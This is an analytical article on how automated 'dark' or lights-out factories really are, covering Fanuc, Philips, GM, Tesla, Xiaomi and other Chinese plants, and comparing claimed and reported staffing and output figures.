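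Total employment at Fanuc has grown while its factories have become more automated. Fanuc's *Integrated Report 2025* (2025) gives 6,327 employees for the group in March 2016 and 10,113 in March 2025, of whom 4,793 worked for the parent company. The group's workforce therefore grew by 60%, while annual sales rose by 28%. These totals include researchers, salespeople and service engineers around the world, so they don't measure how many people a robot plant needs. They could have risen even if Fanuc had cut production staff in every factory.

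### What "robots building robots" leaves out

When a robot at Oshino assembles another robot, it does the last part of a long process. Engineers have already designed the product so that a machine can assemble it, and have written and tested the instructions. Other companies have made some of the parts.

Fanuc began simplifying assembly decades before it had plants full of robots. Shibata's *Growth trajectory of a firm* traces this to losses on custom orders in the years up to 1965, when sales staff accepted almost any request. In 1969, Fanuc responded with a machine-tool control made from standard modules. Workers could assemble it without soldering, using only screwdrivers and spanners, and could combine the modules in more than 60 million ways. Fanuc wanted to serve varied customers cheaply, but standard parts and simple connections also make a product easier for a robot to assemble. Fanuc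 now says that its designers standardize parts, share them between products and consider automated production from the start.

Fanuc says those designers talk to the manufacturing departments every day. It keeps its production in Japan so that development and manufacturing stay close together. The headquarters site has ten research and development buildings beside the factories, and the group spent 46.7 billion yen on research and development in the year to March 2025. Jaikumar found much the same arrangement behind Japan's unattended night shifts in the 1980s. Fanuc's engineers can also change the product, the robot or the robot's controller if one of them causes a recurring fault, which few of Fanuc's customers could do.

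Programming also takes skilled work, which Fanuc is trying to reduce. In October 2026, it introduced a vision product for machining shops with the slogan "Zero Setup. Zero Programming. Just Place the Workpiece." Fanuc's president, Kenji Yamaguchi, describes the shortage of engineers who can automate a factory as a serious problem. Fanuc's *Notice of Convocation of the 57th Ordinary General Meeting of Shareholders* (2026) reports that the company is emphasizing ease of use more because skilled workers are becoming harder to find. It also describes software that lets outside developers control Fanuc's robots with their own AI models. If these products work well, a plant will need less skill to prepare a job, but Fanuc's customers will depend more on the engineers who develop the software.

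The phrase also leaves out the suppliers. Fanuc is unusually self-contained because it machines, casts, presses, molds and paints many of its own parts. But its profiles list no factory for semiconductors or magnets, which its latest servo motors and amplifiers need. The company buys parts from several suppliers and keeps stocks in case deliveries fail. A robot plant that ran for a month with nobody on the floor would still depend on parts that people in other companies' factories had made and delivered before the month began.

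Fanuc's service business brought in 141 billion yen in the year to March 2026, or 16.5% of sales. The company offers more than 16,000 kinds of repair, has over 470 pieces of repair equipment and keeps more than 3 million spare parts, some for products it no longer makes. It says it has repaired over 2.1 million items so far, but the previous year's profile gave 2.2 million, so it must have changed how it counts. Most of this work presumably serves customers, whose robots Fanuc can also monitor remotely, but the robots in its own plants are the same products and can fail in the same ways. Repair departments send their records to the product designers, who can use them when designing the next model.

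### The Philips shaver plant at Drachten

The other standard example of a lights-out factory is the plant in Drachten, in the northern Netherlands, where Philips makes electric shavers. It is commonly described as having 128 robots and only nine human workers, who check quality at the end of the process. The robot count comes from a New York Times article, *Skilled Work, Without the Worker* (Markoff, 2012), which reported 128 robot arms working three shifts a day, all year round. One of them bent connector wires and threaded them into holes almost too small to see. Even in this article, which made the lines famous, people supervised the arms, with glass cages to protect them.

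Markoff also wrote, in a passage that the blog intuitivefred888 (2013) reprinted, that the factory had several dozen workers on each shift, about a tenth as many as its sister plant in Zhuhai, China. The figure of nine dates from the same year and may also be correct, if it covers only the final quality checks. Neither number covers the whole site. Industrial Automation India's *A Future-Proof Assembly Concept for High-End Razors* reports that Drachten has 1,500 employees and makes nearly 8 million three-headed shavers a year. Philips's research and development center for shavers is also there, which accounts for some of the difference.

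The Chinese plant in Zhuhai made 20 million simpler, two-headed shavers a year, about two and a half times Drachten's output. If Zhuhai had ten times as many workers per shift and ran similar shifts, it used about four times as much labor for each shaver. Drachten's saving in labor is therefore large, but much smaller than one would expect from the figure of "nine workers".

These figures are old, and the plant was already expanding when Markoff wrote. RoboticsTomorrow's *Adept and Bremer Werk fur Montagesysteme GmbH Deliver Future-Proof Assembly Concept* (2012) describes nine assembly lines, each with five to eight cells, and four more under construction. The cells worked independently, so staff could disconnect one without rebuilding the line. A later, undated account, Automatyka Online's *Future-proof assembly concept for high-end shavers*, reports 200 robots.

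Unlike Fanuc, Philips also relied on outside skill. The robots came from Adept Technology, an American company, and Assembly Magazine reports that a German integrator, Bremer Werk für Montagesysteme, designed and built the line. The line's flexible feeders, which present loose parts to a robot's camera, made it much easier to switch products. Adept's director of European sales said staff could do this without changing any hardware, after taking a few minutes to teach the system to recognize the new parts.

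## General Motors and Tesla: automation that was partly reversed

Carmakers automated welding and painting long ago, but people still do most of the work in final assembly, where seats, wiring and trim go into the painted body. General Motors (GM) in the 1980s and Tesla in 2017 and 2018 tried to automate much more of final assembly at once. Each then removed some of the new equipment and gave the work back to people, but kept most of its robots.

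### General Motors under Roger Smith

Roger Smith took over GM in 1981, when Japanese companies were selling Americans small, reliable cars at competitive prices. Smith blamed GM's labor costs and expected robots to cut them. The company had 302 robots in 1980 and aimed to have 14,000 by the end of the decade, according to Assembly Magazine. Lean Blog's *GM Spent $90 Billion on Automation* (2016) describes the ultimate goal as a lights-out factory with nobody inside except a security guard.

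The cost of GM's automation program is often overstated. Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution* puts it at $40 billion to $45 billion and quotes GM's finance chief, who said in 1986 that the company had spent $45 billion since 1980. But that $45 billion covered the whole automotive business, and GM planned to spend another $34.7 billion by 1989. Lean Blog's figure of $90 billion is therefore plausible for GM's total capital spending over the decade, but much too high for automation alone.

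GM's showpiece was the Detroit-Hamtramck assembly plant, which opened in 1985 to build large, expensive cars such as the Cadillac Seville. *GM's Plants*, from the University of Texas at Austin, lists a $500 million investment, 260 robots and 50 automated guided vehicles. Assembly Magazine puts the total number of programmable devices at 2,000. GM expected robots to do the heavy lifting and many of the complex tasks, but it never meant the plant to run without workers.

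The robots sprayed paint on each other, and the computers sent instructions that put body parts on the wrong vehicles. IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* (1991), which takes these examples from a book by the analyst Maryann Keller, adds that lines stood still for hours while technicians debugged the software. In Japan, by contrast, the engineers in Jaikumar's study removed the causes of failure before they left a system to run alone. Hamtramck's monitoring computers produced more data than workers had time to read, so adjustments to the robots came too late, according to the University of Texas at Austin. A year after opening, the plant was still running at half capacity.

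GM removed the unproven technology, and the plant manager, Larry Tibbitts, told IndustryWeek that this step alone improved production. GM still used robots, and by 2001 the plant had more than 1,100 of them, four times as many as at the start, along with 3,377 hourly workers and 247 salaried staff. Automotive Design & Production reports that the labor needed for each car fell from 43.1 hours in 1999 to 30.4 in 2001. The plant's managers credited better maintenance, problem solving by workers, and devices that prevented mistakes, such as lights that showed which part to pick.

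The Vanguard plant in Saginaw, Michigan, was a much smaller project and came closer to the idea of a factory without people. GM planned it as a "factory of the future" where 42 workers over two shifts would make axles for front-wheel-drive cars. It was to cost $52 million, or more than $1.2 million per worker. Kochan (1988), in *‘Learning laboratory’ aims to perfect automation concepts*, describes extensive use of robots, guided vehicles and vision systems in a plant that was still unfinished. In April 1988 the machining area was fully operational, but the assembly area had barely reached commissioning, and GM had not yet built the automated kitting area, which was to gather the parts for each axle.

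Saginaw, like Yamazaki and Fanuc, thus got machining to work before assembly. There is little good evidence on how well the plant ran after that. One reader of Lean Blog recalled visiting in about 1988 and finding the lights on and output very slow, but this recollection came decades later.

### The comparison with NUMMI

GM already had a very different plant in Fremont, California. In 1983 it had formed New United Motor Manufacturing Inc. (NUMMI) with Toyota to build small cars in a vacant GM factory under Toyota's management. Toyota did not automate the plant heavily. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Failure Reasons*, Toyota reduced the number of job classifications, organized workers into teams and gave them more power to stop the line when they saw a problem.

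By late 1986, NUMMI had the highest productivity and quality of any GM plant in the country, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants*. Two of GM's newest automated plants, one of them in Detroit, employed more people and were less productive than many older factories run by American competitors. According to the Texas account, NUMMI only matched GM's high-tech factories, which would still be striking because Toyota had spent much less on equipment.

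The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of automation, because NUMMI had new management as well as older machines, and it built a version of the Toyota Corolla, a simpler car than a Cadillac. The comparison shows that a plant could reach high productivity without advanced automation, but not that the same managers would have done worse with more robots.

Other GM plants tried to copy the methods. When Buick City, in Flint, Michigan, was cut to one shift in 1987 because of poor quality and slow sales, its production manager visited Fremont and brought back a book on NUMMI's six-step process for solving problems. He told The Christian Science Monitor, for its article *Buick Sets Pace for General Motors*, that workers took to it immediately.

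Lutz, who held senior posts at GM, Ford and Chrysler, argues in the Tuck case study that GM's accounting hid part of the cost of automation. GM counted the assembly workers it no longer needed, he says, but forgot the technicians who replaced them and cost much more per person. If he is right, Hamtramck needed more skill on site than a conventional plant, on every shift.

### Tesla's Model 3 line

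Tesla later took over the NUMMI building in Fremont and chose it for the Model 3, its first attempt at a mass-market car. According to Gardner Business Media's *Tesla Dials Back on Factory Automation*, Tesla planned a highly automated factory with robotic final assembly, which it expected to lower production costs. Analysts at Sanford C. Bernstein called the idea a fallacy in March 2018. One of them, Max Warburton, told BloombergQuint, in *Musk Tips Tesla Cap to Humans After Robots Undercut Model 3*, that many companies had already tried to automate final assembly and that it didn't work.

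Production had started in 2017 and was far behind schedule. In April 2018 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told CBS that the factory had used a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts" to move parts, and that Tesla had removed all of it because it wasn't working. The same day he wrote that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and that humans were underrated (Korosec, 2018, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits ‘Humans Are Underrated’*).

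The best-known failure was a robot that laid fiberglass mats on top of the battery pack. Musk described it to investors in the *TSLA Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018). The robot used a vision system to find each mat, but it often put the mat in the wrong place or failed to pick it up, and the line kept stopping. Musk then asked whether the car needed the mats. Tesla compared cabin noise with and without them, found no difference, and dropped the part.

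That robot needed maintenance engineers around the clock, and Musk told investors that they cost far more than paying people to place the mats by hand. Lutz made the same complaint about GM. In both cases, automation had replaced a simple job with a skilled one.

Final assembly had a bigger problem. Tesla had designed its main line, GA3, around hundreds of robotic lifters that brought components to the cars. Tesla (2018) told shareholders that the lifters broke down relatively often and that the line was very densely packed, which made it much harder than expected to increase output. The company therefore built a second line, GA4, in a large tent beside the factory. GA4 was simpler and relied mainly on manual work, with a layout like Tesla's older Model S and X line.

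CleanTechnica's *Tesla Plays “Get Outta Hell Free” Card With Model 3 Production* (2018) reports that Tesla flew GA4 in from Germany and assembled it in a couple of weeks. The German origin is probably a mix-up, since Tesla's letter to shareholders that spring describes a German-built line for battery modules, the blocks of cells that make up a pack.

| Period in 2018 | Model 3s built per week |
|---|---|
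| January to March, average | About 760 |
| Best week before the mid-April shutdown | 2,270 |
| Last week of June | 5,031 |
| July | About 5,000, in several weeks |

Tesla (2018) reported that GA4, the line in the tent, built about 20% of the cars in the last week of June. That is about 1,000 cars, which leaves 4,000 for GA3. If GA3 built all 2,270 cars in the April week, the tent accounts for a little over a third of the increase since then, though it is often given most of the credit. The rest came from GA3, with its remaining automation. Tesla had also cleared a long-standing bottleneck in battery modules by late June, so changes to GA3 cannot explain all of that line's gain.

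Tesla also reversed only part of its automation. Tesla (2018) admitted to adding "too much automation too quickly", but reported cutting back only in parts of the battery module line, part of the system for moving materials and two steps of general assembly. Stamping, welding, painting and battery pack assembly remained highly automated. In Tesla's *TSLA Q2 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), Musk said that the company had made some automatic steps manual and some manual steps automatic.

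Tesla reported that the two assembly lines had roughly equal costs and quality. It also said that general assembly, excluding components, made up about 3% of the cost of a Model 3. Even a line with no workers could therefore have saved at most about 3% of the car's cost, while every stoppage delayed cars that were nearly complete.

### Why the machines failed

The mats are the clearest example of the trouble robots have with flexible materials. A rigid part keeps its shape, so its position and angle are enough for a robot to locate all of it. A mat can fold or sag in many ways, and its shape changes again when the gripper closes on it. A person corrects for this by touch without thinking about it. But the mats were one part among thousands, and soft materials were not the main cause of either company's wider difficulties.

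Variation between parts caused two kinds of problems. Hamtramck built several models on one line, so its computers had to match each component to the right car, and sometimes they failed. At Tesla, some parts arrived wrong and had to go back to the supplier. A worker may notice a bad part or make a slightly imperfect one fit, whereas a robot will usually jam or install the part anyway. Tesla had tried to limit variety by designing one standard body frame for the Model 3, compared with more than 80 for the Model S.

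Because the stations were linked, a small fault in one could stop the whole line, which is also why a long line rarely runs unattended for a month. If a line needs 300 lifters that fail independently, and each works 99.9% of the time, the line runs 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰). If each lifter works 99% of the time, the line runs only 5% of the time. Tesla did not publish the real figures. Workers can sometimes carry a part by hand when a lifter fails, but a densely packed line leaves little room for that.

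GM's engineers understood this problem. For a family of cars called the GM10, they planned to replace the moving assembly line with guided vehicles that carried each body between independent work cells, so a car with a fault could wait in its cell while the others went around it. But the computers and vehicles still had too many bugs, and in 1986 GM went back to a conventional line to avoid delaying the cars. Smith conceded that "the software has been a problem."

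The most important cause was that both companies automated processes before they were stable. GM's guided vehicles illustrate this because the idea itself was sound. Machine Design's *On the Chevy Volt production line* reports that such vehicles had become commonplace at Hamtramck by about 2010. It also recalls a 1980s robot that positioned windshields while a worker stood by, reading a newspaper between cars, because GM was still working out the robot's bugs.

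Tesla's mat robot was an extreme case, since the company automated a step before checking whether it was necessary. Musk gave another example of an unnecessary step. Every battery pack had a hole for a front motor, so on cars without one Tesla had to cover the hole with a plate, which was also something else that could fail. Fanuc had 11 years to learn from its first automated cabinet plant before opening the next, but Tesla was trying to fix the product, the machines and the process in the same few months, with hundreds of thousands of customers waiting.

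### What has changed since

Better vision, robots that learn and simpler products have removed some of these obstacles. At GM's Cadillac plant in Tennessee, a robot uses cameras and laser ranging to guide a seat through the door opening of a moving car and set it in place. The Manufacturing Leadership Council's *Digital Manufacturing in Action at GM's Cadillac Plant in Tennessee* calls this a first for GM. In 2018, Tesla already listed seats among the parts it installed automatically, so some final assembly work could be automated even then.

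There is less evidence on soft parts. Kim and colleagues tested a soldering robot that could handle flexible cables and recover from a jam, which Tesla's mat robot evidently could not do. But a car line has to repeat hundreds of different tasks every minute or two, so a test of one slow cell does not show that a whole line could work this way.

Redesign has probably helped more reliably, because removing a part removes any chance of it jamming. Tesla has since pursued this idea on a much larger scale. It planned to cast a huge portion of a $25,000 car as a single piece, although by April 2024 the car's future was unclear, according to Michigan Public (2024). However, large castings mostly replace stamped and welded pieces, and robots already did nearly all the welding, so the castings reduce the need for robots more than the need for workers. Workers or robots still have to install the seats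 and wiring.

GM has also come closest to lights-out production in the body shop. Kettering University reports that robots at one of GM's later plants weld bodies in the dark because nobody works near them. Hamtramck, now called Factory Zero, builds electric trucks and is adding robots to final assembly. GM has installed about 50 Fanuc robot arms there to attach components, while 1,300 workers remained out of work after a supposedly temporary layoff, according to Ars Technica's *GM installs robots at flagship EV factory after laying off 1,300 workers* (2026). Assembly Magazine reports that the plant is also testing software that checks every weld on every body, whereas inspectors used to check four parts a shift.

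Nobody seems to have published a figure for how much of Tesla's car assembly was automated in 2025 or 2026. In early 2025, a major update to the Model Y still required planned downtime at all the factories that make it, and reduced deliveries (Tesla, 2025).

In 2026 Tesla ended production of the Model S and X at Fremont to make room for Optimus, its humanoid robot. Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026) reports that Musk warned output would be "quite slow" at first because the robot has 10,000 unique parts and the production line is entirely new. On another call with investors, he said that the newer the parts, the harder it is to increase production, and that for Optimus everything is new.

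## China's dark factories for phones, appliances and machine tools

China's best-known dark factory assembles phones, which is harder to automate than the metal cutting that Yamazaki and Fanuc left running at night. Xiaomi, which makes phones, home appliances and cars, launched the plant in February 2024 in Changping, on the northern outskirts of Beijing. It cost 2.4 billion yuan (about $330 million) and has 11 production lines, and Xiaomi told investors that the plant could make about ten million phones a year. Xiaomi's own figures indicate a slower rate and some human workers, contrary to the popular account in the title of BGR's *Xiaomi's Dark Robot Factory Can Make A Phone Every Second Without People*.

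### One phone per second

The Changping plant has a stated capacity of 10 million phones a year. A factory that finished one every second, day and night, would make 31.5 million. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* puts the real rate at one every 3.15 seconds and calls the one-per-second slogan an exaggeration. When the plant opened to publicity in July 2024, Fei reported in the Chinese newspaper Securities Times that it could make up to 30,000 phones a day, which fits the stated capacity if the plant runs for about 333 days a year.

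Journalists on later visits heard a different figure, one phone every six seconds. In *Factory visit at Xiaomi*, Schmidt gives this as the speed of a single line, or 600 phones an hour.

| Figure | Time per phone | Phones a year, running nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| The slogan | 1 second | 31.5 million |
| Daily maximum of 30,000 | 2.9 seconds | 11 million |
| Stated annual capacity | 3.2 seconds | 10 million |
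| One line at 600 an hour | 6 seconds | 5.3 million |
| Eleven lines at 600 an hour | 0.55 seconds | 57.8 million |

The bottom two rows are hard to reconcile with the rest. Two lines at 600 phones an hour could make the plant's whole annual output, so the other nine must run more slowly, stand idle for much of the year or do something else. Fei reports that the plant also makes electronic parts for cars, which may explain some of the difference. Zhakiyanova (2026), in *Inside Xiaomi's Beijing factory*, attributes the 600 an hour to the whole plant, but at that rate the plant could make only 5.3 million phones a year. The slogan may have begun as a peak rate, since six lines at 600 an hour would together finish a phone every second.

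A finished phone comes off the line at Xiaomi's factory every six seconds. Duc (2026), in *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds*, reports this interval as the time it takes to make a phone. But each phone goes through more than 200 steps, and near the end it sits in a chamber that simulates long use. A chamber holds more than 2,400 phones, so a line making 600 an hour would need at least four hours to fill one.

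### How "key processes" became "no humans"

Lei Jun, Xiaomi's founder and chief executive, presented the factory in a short video in July 2024 and said that "100% of the key processes are automated." New Atlas' *Xiaomi's self-optimizing autonomous factory will make 10M+ phones a year* quotes him, but opens by describing the whole factory as 100% automated, with no humans working on the lines. It also mentions a few people in gowns and caps monitoring production in a "war room". A year later, *No lights, no workers* (Lam, 2025) described a plant that ran around the clock without any human presence.

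Leaving out the word "key" matters because Xiaomi decides which processes are "key". The company gives an automation rate of 81% for the production lines as a whole. Both claims appear in Xiaomi Communications' *小米通讯技术有限公司公开发行公司债券募集说明书* (2026), a bond prospectus from one of the group's core subsidiaries. The subsidiary claimed no more than 81% even though it was raising money largely for smart manufacturing and so had a reason to make its factories sound advanced. But it was also vouching to investors for the document's accuracy.

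Xiaomi does not seem to have published what the 81% measures. If it is the share of production steps that are automated, people still carry out at least 38 of the 200 or more steps.

Changping also makes only a small share of Xiaomi's phones. According to Xiaomi's *2025 Annual Report*, the company shipped 165.2 million phones that year, so the plant at full capacity would have supplied about 6% of them. Xiaomi Communications states in the prospectus that outside partners do the great majority of its product assembly. Most Xiaomi phones would therefore still come from other companies' factories even if Changping had no workers.

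### The people on the line

When Zhakiyanova visited in April 2026, the assembly halls were bright and white, and about 220 workers looked after a 310-meter production line. They inspected phones, stepped in when something went wrong and had final responsibility for quality. That is one person for every 1.4 meters of line if all 220 work at the same time, or one for every 4.2 meters if the figure covers three shifts.

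Xiaomi presents its use of 220 employees as a saving, and it is a large one. According to Schmidt, a conventional line needed about 450 employees and 600 meters to make 300 phones an hour. If the 220 and the 450 both count the people on one shift, the labor in each phone has fallen from 90 minutes to 22. Counting shifts differently would change both times but not their ratio, as long as Xiaomi counted both lines the same way. However, Xiaomi chose the conventional line for this comparison and may have picked a slow one.

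Driverless carts carry components through the plant, and software tracks the stock and orders more. But people still load the components into the machines that place them on circuit boards, and they move finished phones to the packaging equipment, as Duc reports. People also do delicate jobs. Schmidt saw workers cleaning camera lenses under a microscope in a clean room, although Xiaomi claims dust control as one advantage of having so few people around.

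The plant's software, which Xiaomi calls its Hyper Intelligent Manufacturing Platform, can correct some problems before they stop the line. If the weather makes an adhesive thicker or thinner, the software recalculates the pump pressure so that the bond stays strong. When equipment develops a fault, Schmidt reports, the system sounds an alarm and technicians intervene immediately. According to Fei, it sends a repair order to frontline engineers. The platform therefore often relies on people to help solve the problems that Lei says it can "identify and solve".

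Xiaomi has also said that the platform can diagnose equipment problems independently. That would matter more than automating another assembly task, because diagnosis took up a fifth of maintenance and repair downtime in the Augsburg study, and the Mitsubishi manager's estimate was much higher. But Xiaomi does not seem to have published how often the diagnoses are right. iF Design's *Xiaomi Hyper Intelligent Manufacturing Platform* (2026), a design award entry, credits the software's early warnings with a 70% cut in unplanned downtime but does not give the starting level. The entry lists production operators, shop floor operators and equipment managers among the software's intended users.

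People still do the maintenance, according to SlashGear. A group from Tsinghua University in Beijing toured the plant in April 2025, and Basnet (2025) reports in *Immersion Day at Xiaomi* that Xiaomi's equipment and AI allow "automated maintenance" and reduce the need for manual oversight. "Automated maintenance" probably means monitoring and scheduling, and none of the visitors describes a robot that replaces a worn part.

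The people who do this work have an advantage that workers at most factories lack, because Xiaomi developed all of the plant's manufacturing software and 96.8% of its hardware, including some 4,000 machines. If a test station keeps failing, the company can have its own engineers redesign it, as Fanuc did with the robot cables in its cabinet plant. In this respect Changping resembles the Japanese systems in Jaikumar's study.

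Phone makers bring out new models far more often than makers of machine tools, so their automated lines need to be quick to convert. Schmidt reports that Xiaomi can convert a line for a new model in ten hours, down from a week. The equipment uses standard platforms with interchangeable modules, so most of a machine can stay in place. At 600 phones an hour, a ten-hour changeover reduces output by 6,000 phones, and a week-long one by about 100,000. Presumably technicians swap the modules and check the first phones. The ten hours can't include the time people spend beforehand designing and programming the new modules.

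No visitor mentions a line running with nobody present. Xiaomi says the plant runs 24 hours a day, but a staffed factory can also do that with enough shifts.

### Foxconn's earlier plans

Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles phones for Apple and other brands, had plans for fully automated lines years before Xiaomi opened Changping. Reports of the results usually give the number of jobs lost. TechSpot, for example, puts Foxconn's 2016 workforce cut at 60,000, with machines taking over the work. It would be more useful to know how many people stayed and whether any line ran unattended. There seems to be no good public account of how the planned lines turned out.

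Changying Precision Technology has a similar reputation. Lam, citing China Daily, reports that the company replaced 90% of its workforce with automated systems. Even if that figure is accurate, the remaining 10% may well include the people who repair and reset the machines.

The best evidence on phone assembly in general is indirect. In April 2026, Xiaomi Communications warned in its list of business risks that rising labor costs in China would increase what it pays its contract manufacturers, and that strikes, labor shortages or equipment failures could interrupt their work. Wages and strikes would be minor risks if these factories ran without people. The warning covers Xiaomi's contractors as a group, so it doesn't establish what happened on any particular Foxconn line.

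### Air conditioners in Wuhan, Guangzhou and Zhuhai

Air conditioners have fewer tiny parts than phones, and much of each unit is sheet metal and molded plastic. Xiaomi opened an air conditioner plant in Wuhan in December 2025. According to All About Industries, it finishes a unit every 6.5 seconds. Molding and sheet metal work are 100% automated and need no human intervention under normal conditions, and machines handle 94% of the logistics. Repair crews are still needed when something goes wrong. The article gives no automation rate for assembly. If people still do much of that work, the plant follows the same pattern as GM's at Saginaw.

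TCL, a Chinese electronics and appliance company, has made a bolder claim about its new air-conditioner plant in Guangzhou. *Smart manufacturing brings about AI-native factories in China* (Yan, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, describes an "unmanned assembly line" in a dark workshop that makes an air conditioner every seven seconds. The plant's first phase cost nearly 2 billion yuan and has three "lights-out" factories with ten production lines. Its 32,000 sensors supply data to more than 2,000 AI agents, programs that each handle part of the plant's work.

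The production figures are plausible. One unit every seven seconds is 4.5 million a year, close to the 4 million or so that TCL expected to make in 2026, which is half of the plant's designed capacity. The seven-second rate is therefore probably for the whole site rather than one line.

Staffing is much harder to judge because Yan doesn't say how many people the factory employs or who maintains the equipment. Yan gives the most detail about inspection, where infrared sensors check for leaking refrigerant and special lighting helps the system find tiny visible flaws. This is useful progress, since Fanuc still found visual inspection hard to automate at Tsukuba, but inspection is only one of the jobs people do on an assembly line. TCL plans to use the same model at new bases in Thailand and Pakistan, which should show how well it works far from the engineers who developed it.

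Yan's report does give a staffing figure for Gree, one of TCL's competitors. At its plant in the Jinwan district of Zhuhai, Gree reached an automation rate of 80% on a 480-meter line for outdoor units and cut the number of people there from more than 70 to 20. Xiaomi claims almost the same rate at Changping, yet has about 17 times as many people per meter of line. Phones need more delicate work than outdoor units, and the two companies may count shifts differently. Still, an estimate of one plant's staff based on the other's automation rate would be far off.

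### Machine tools at night, and ore from two kilometers away

Shenyang Machine Tool, in northeastern China, makes machine tools, as Yamazaki does, and has a similar night shift. Another Xinhua report, *探访“黑灯工厂”* (Wu and Hong, 2026), describes one of its workshops at ten in the evening, with hardly a person in sight. Driverless carts delivered workpieces to more than ten gantry machining centers, large machines whose cutting head travels on a bridge above the part. Robot arms then gripped the pieces and clamped them in place. Yamazaki's operators clamped pieces by hand at Oguchi, so the Shenyang workshop has automated the step that limited how long Oguchi could run.

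Wang Xianchun, who manages a section of the plant, told Wu and Hong that one worker used to mind one or two machines at most, loading and unloading them by hand. At that ratio, more than ten machines would have needed at least five or six operators on each shift. Wang gave no current staffing figure. The automated line is 50% more efficient, and the company has converted three workshops in this way.

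The workshop's AI system monitors key areas for open flames and smoking, and another system manages the lighting, which suggests that people still spend time there. The workshop most likely has a staffed day shift, as at Yamazaki and Fabco-Air, although Wu and Hong describe only the night.

The same report covers an ore-processing plant owned by Guanbaoshan Mining, part of the steel group Ansteel. Robots do the inspection rounds and cleaning on the floor where two large ball mills grind the ore in rotating drums. Staff control the entire process from a center two kilometers away.

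Ansteel has moved these people away from the mills, but it still needs them to operate the plant. Remote control is easier here than it would be in a phone factory, because an ore plant makes much the same product all the time and rarely needs a changeover. The inspection robots probably help with diagnosis, because they can add pictures and readings taken at the machines to what the control room's screens show.

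Technicians still have to go to the mill to replace heavy parts, which wear out as they grind rock. A technician two kilometers away can get there within minutes, so the plant can have an empty floor and still have skilled workers nearby. Wu and Hong do not say how many people work in the control center or on the repair crew.

### Company figures and state media

The wildest claims about Changping began abroad, not in Chinese state media. Xinhua's *China's Xiaomi opens new factory in Beijing* (2024), citing a district government source, reported that robots did "the majority of the work". That was more accurate than much of the later foreign coverage, in which writers dropped Lei's qualification about key processes and then repeated one another.

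The state reports are weak on staffing. Yan describes TCL's investment, capacity, sensors, server cabinets and AI agents, but not its workers. Wu and Hong report how much energy the Shenyang workshop saves, but not how many people work the day shift. For these plants, both reports quote only managers, who have good reason to stress the technology. The investment and capacity figures are fairly safe to use, partly because readers can catch a large error by comparing them with other numbers, such as annual output, but they can't check the word "unmanned" in this way.

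Visitors' accounts are better evidence, but they aren't independent of Xiaomi. The company invited Schmidt, banned photography inside the factory and supplied the pictures. Schmidt and Zhakiyanova both give the figures of 220 workers and 310 meters, but they almost certainly got them from the company, so their agreement doesn't confirm the figures. Both saw people working on the line, so the claim that the plant has no workers is false.

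Xiaomi also has reasons to change its emphasis, since a small workforce impresses investors but attracts criticism over lost jobs. According to All About Industries, Xiaomi often called Changping a "dark factory" at first but now does so less because Western media focused on the negative side. That article also calls for some caution, because it repeats the slogan of a phone per second and reports the Wuhan launch in the past tense despite being dated three days before it.

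The most useful staffing claims compare two headcounts for a specific piece of equipment, such as Gree's drop from more than 70 people to 20 on one line. Even these probably count only the people stationed there. A company could leave out maintenance staff, programmers and outside contractors without saying anything false, much as Yamazaki did at Oguchi, so it is safest to treat such a number as a minimum.

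### What counts as a smart factory

China's official totals count "smart factories", not dark factories, though they are sometimes taken as evidence of how far dark factories have spread. Wu and Hong report more than 56,000 smart factories at the basic level, more than 9,000 at the advanced level, more than 500 rated excellent and 15 rated leading.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) runs the scheme with other government bodies. Under MIIT's notice for the 2025 round, *关于开展2025年度智能工厂梯度培育行动的通知* (2025), companies assess themselves for the basic level, which has by far the most factories. Provincial authorities certify the advanced level, though some large groups owned by the central government certify their own plants. A factory has to rate itself as basic before it can become advanced, so adding the totals for each level may count some factories more than once.

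MIIT's *智能工厂梯度培育要素条件（2025年版）* (2025) requires a basic-level factory to connect its main equipment to a network, collect its core data in real time, automate its key production steps and use software to manage production and the business. A plant with a full crew on every shift could meet all of these conditions. As with Lei's claim about Changping, much depends on which steps count as "key".

Basic and advanced factories must score at least level two on a national scale of "smart manufacturing maturity", excellent ones at least level three, and leading ones at least level four. For all four grades, the company must also have a team of specialists in smart manufacturing.

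## China's highly automated car plants

Xiaomi's car plant in Beijing finishes a car every 76 seconds, with 1,000 people on each of two shifts. Nikkei Asia's *China's Xiaomi takes on Tesla, armed with 1,000 EV factory robots* gives these figures from a 2025 visit. That is about 21 hours of labor per car. GM's Hamtramck plant needed 30.4 hours in 2001, though its cars were bigger and the count may have covered different departments. Xiaomi has probably saved a good deal of labor, but each car still takes more than two and a half days of one person's work.

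### From the press shop to final assembly

A car plant presses sheet metal into panels, welds the panels into a body, paints the body and then installs everything else. Machines can do nearly all the direct work in the first three steps because the parts are stiff and arrive in the same position every time. In the press shop, automatic arms carry each sheet from one press to the next. In the body shop, fixtures clamp the panels so that each robot can repeat a stored path and weld the same points. Painting robots also follow stored paths around a body of known shape.

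Xiaomi avoids some welding by casting large sections in one piece. According to Nikkei Asia, a single casting above the rear wheels replaces 72 parts that would need welding at 840 points. Lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, scan the castings, and Xiaomi claims its software finds defects with nearly 100% accuracy.

Some inspection in the body shop is automated too. When Zeekr, an electric-car brand of the Geely group, began production at its Ningbo plant in 2021, EV Design & Manufacturing reported that the welding line measured car bodies as they passed and tested the welds with ultrasound.

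Final assembly is much harder to automate, partly because many of the parts are flexible, like the mats that Tesla's robot could not handle. Another flexible part is the wiring harness, the bundle of cables that connects a car's electrical parts. A worker has to thread it through openings in the body and push the connectors into place by feel. Much of the work also takes place inside the car, where a large robot arm has little room.

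The parts also vary from one car to the next. Zeekr offers buyers millions of configurations of a single model, according to CarSifu's *Zeekr Intelligent Factory*. Most of those choices don't affect the robots that work on the body, but whoever installs the interior has to deal with them.

Lu Peng, who directs final-assembly technology at the Chinese carmaker FAW, gives a similar explanation in Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026). Lu says conventional robots follow preset programs along fixed paths and sense their surroundings poorly. They also have to work behind barriers or slow down near people, which is a serious drawback where hundreds of people share the line.

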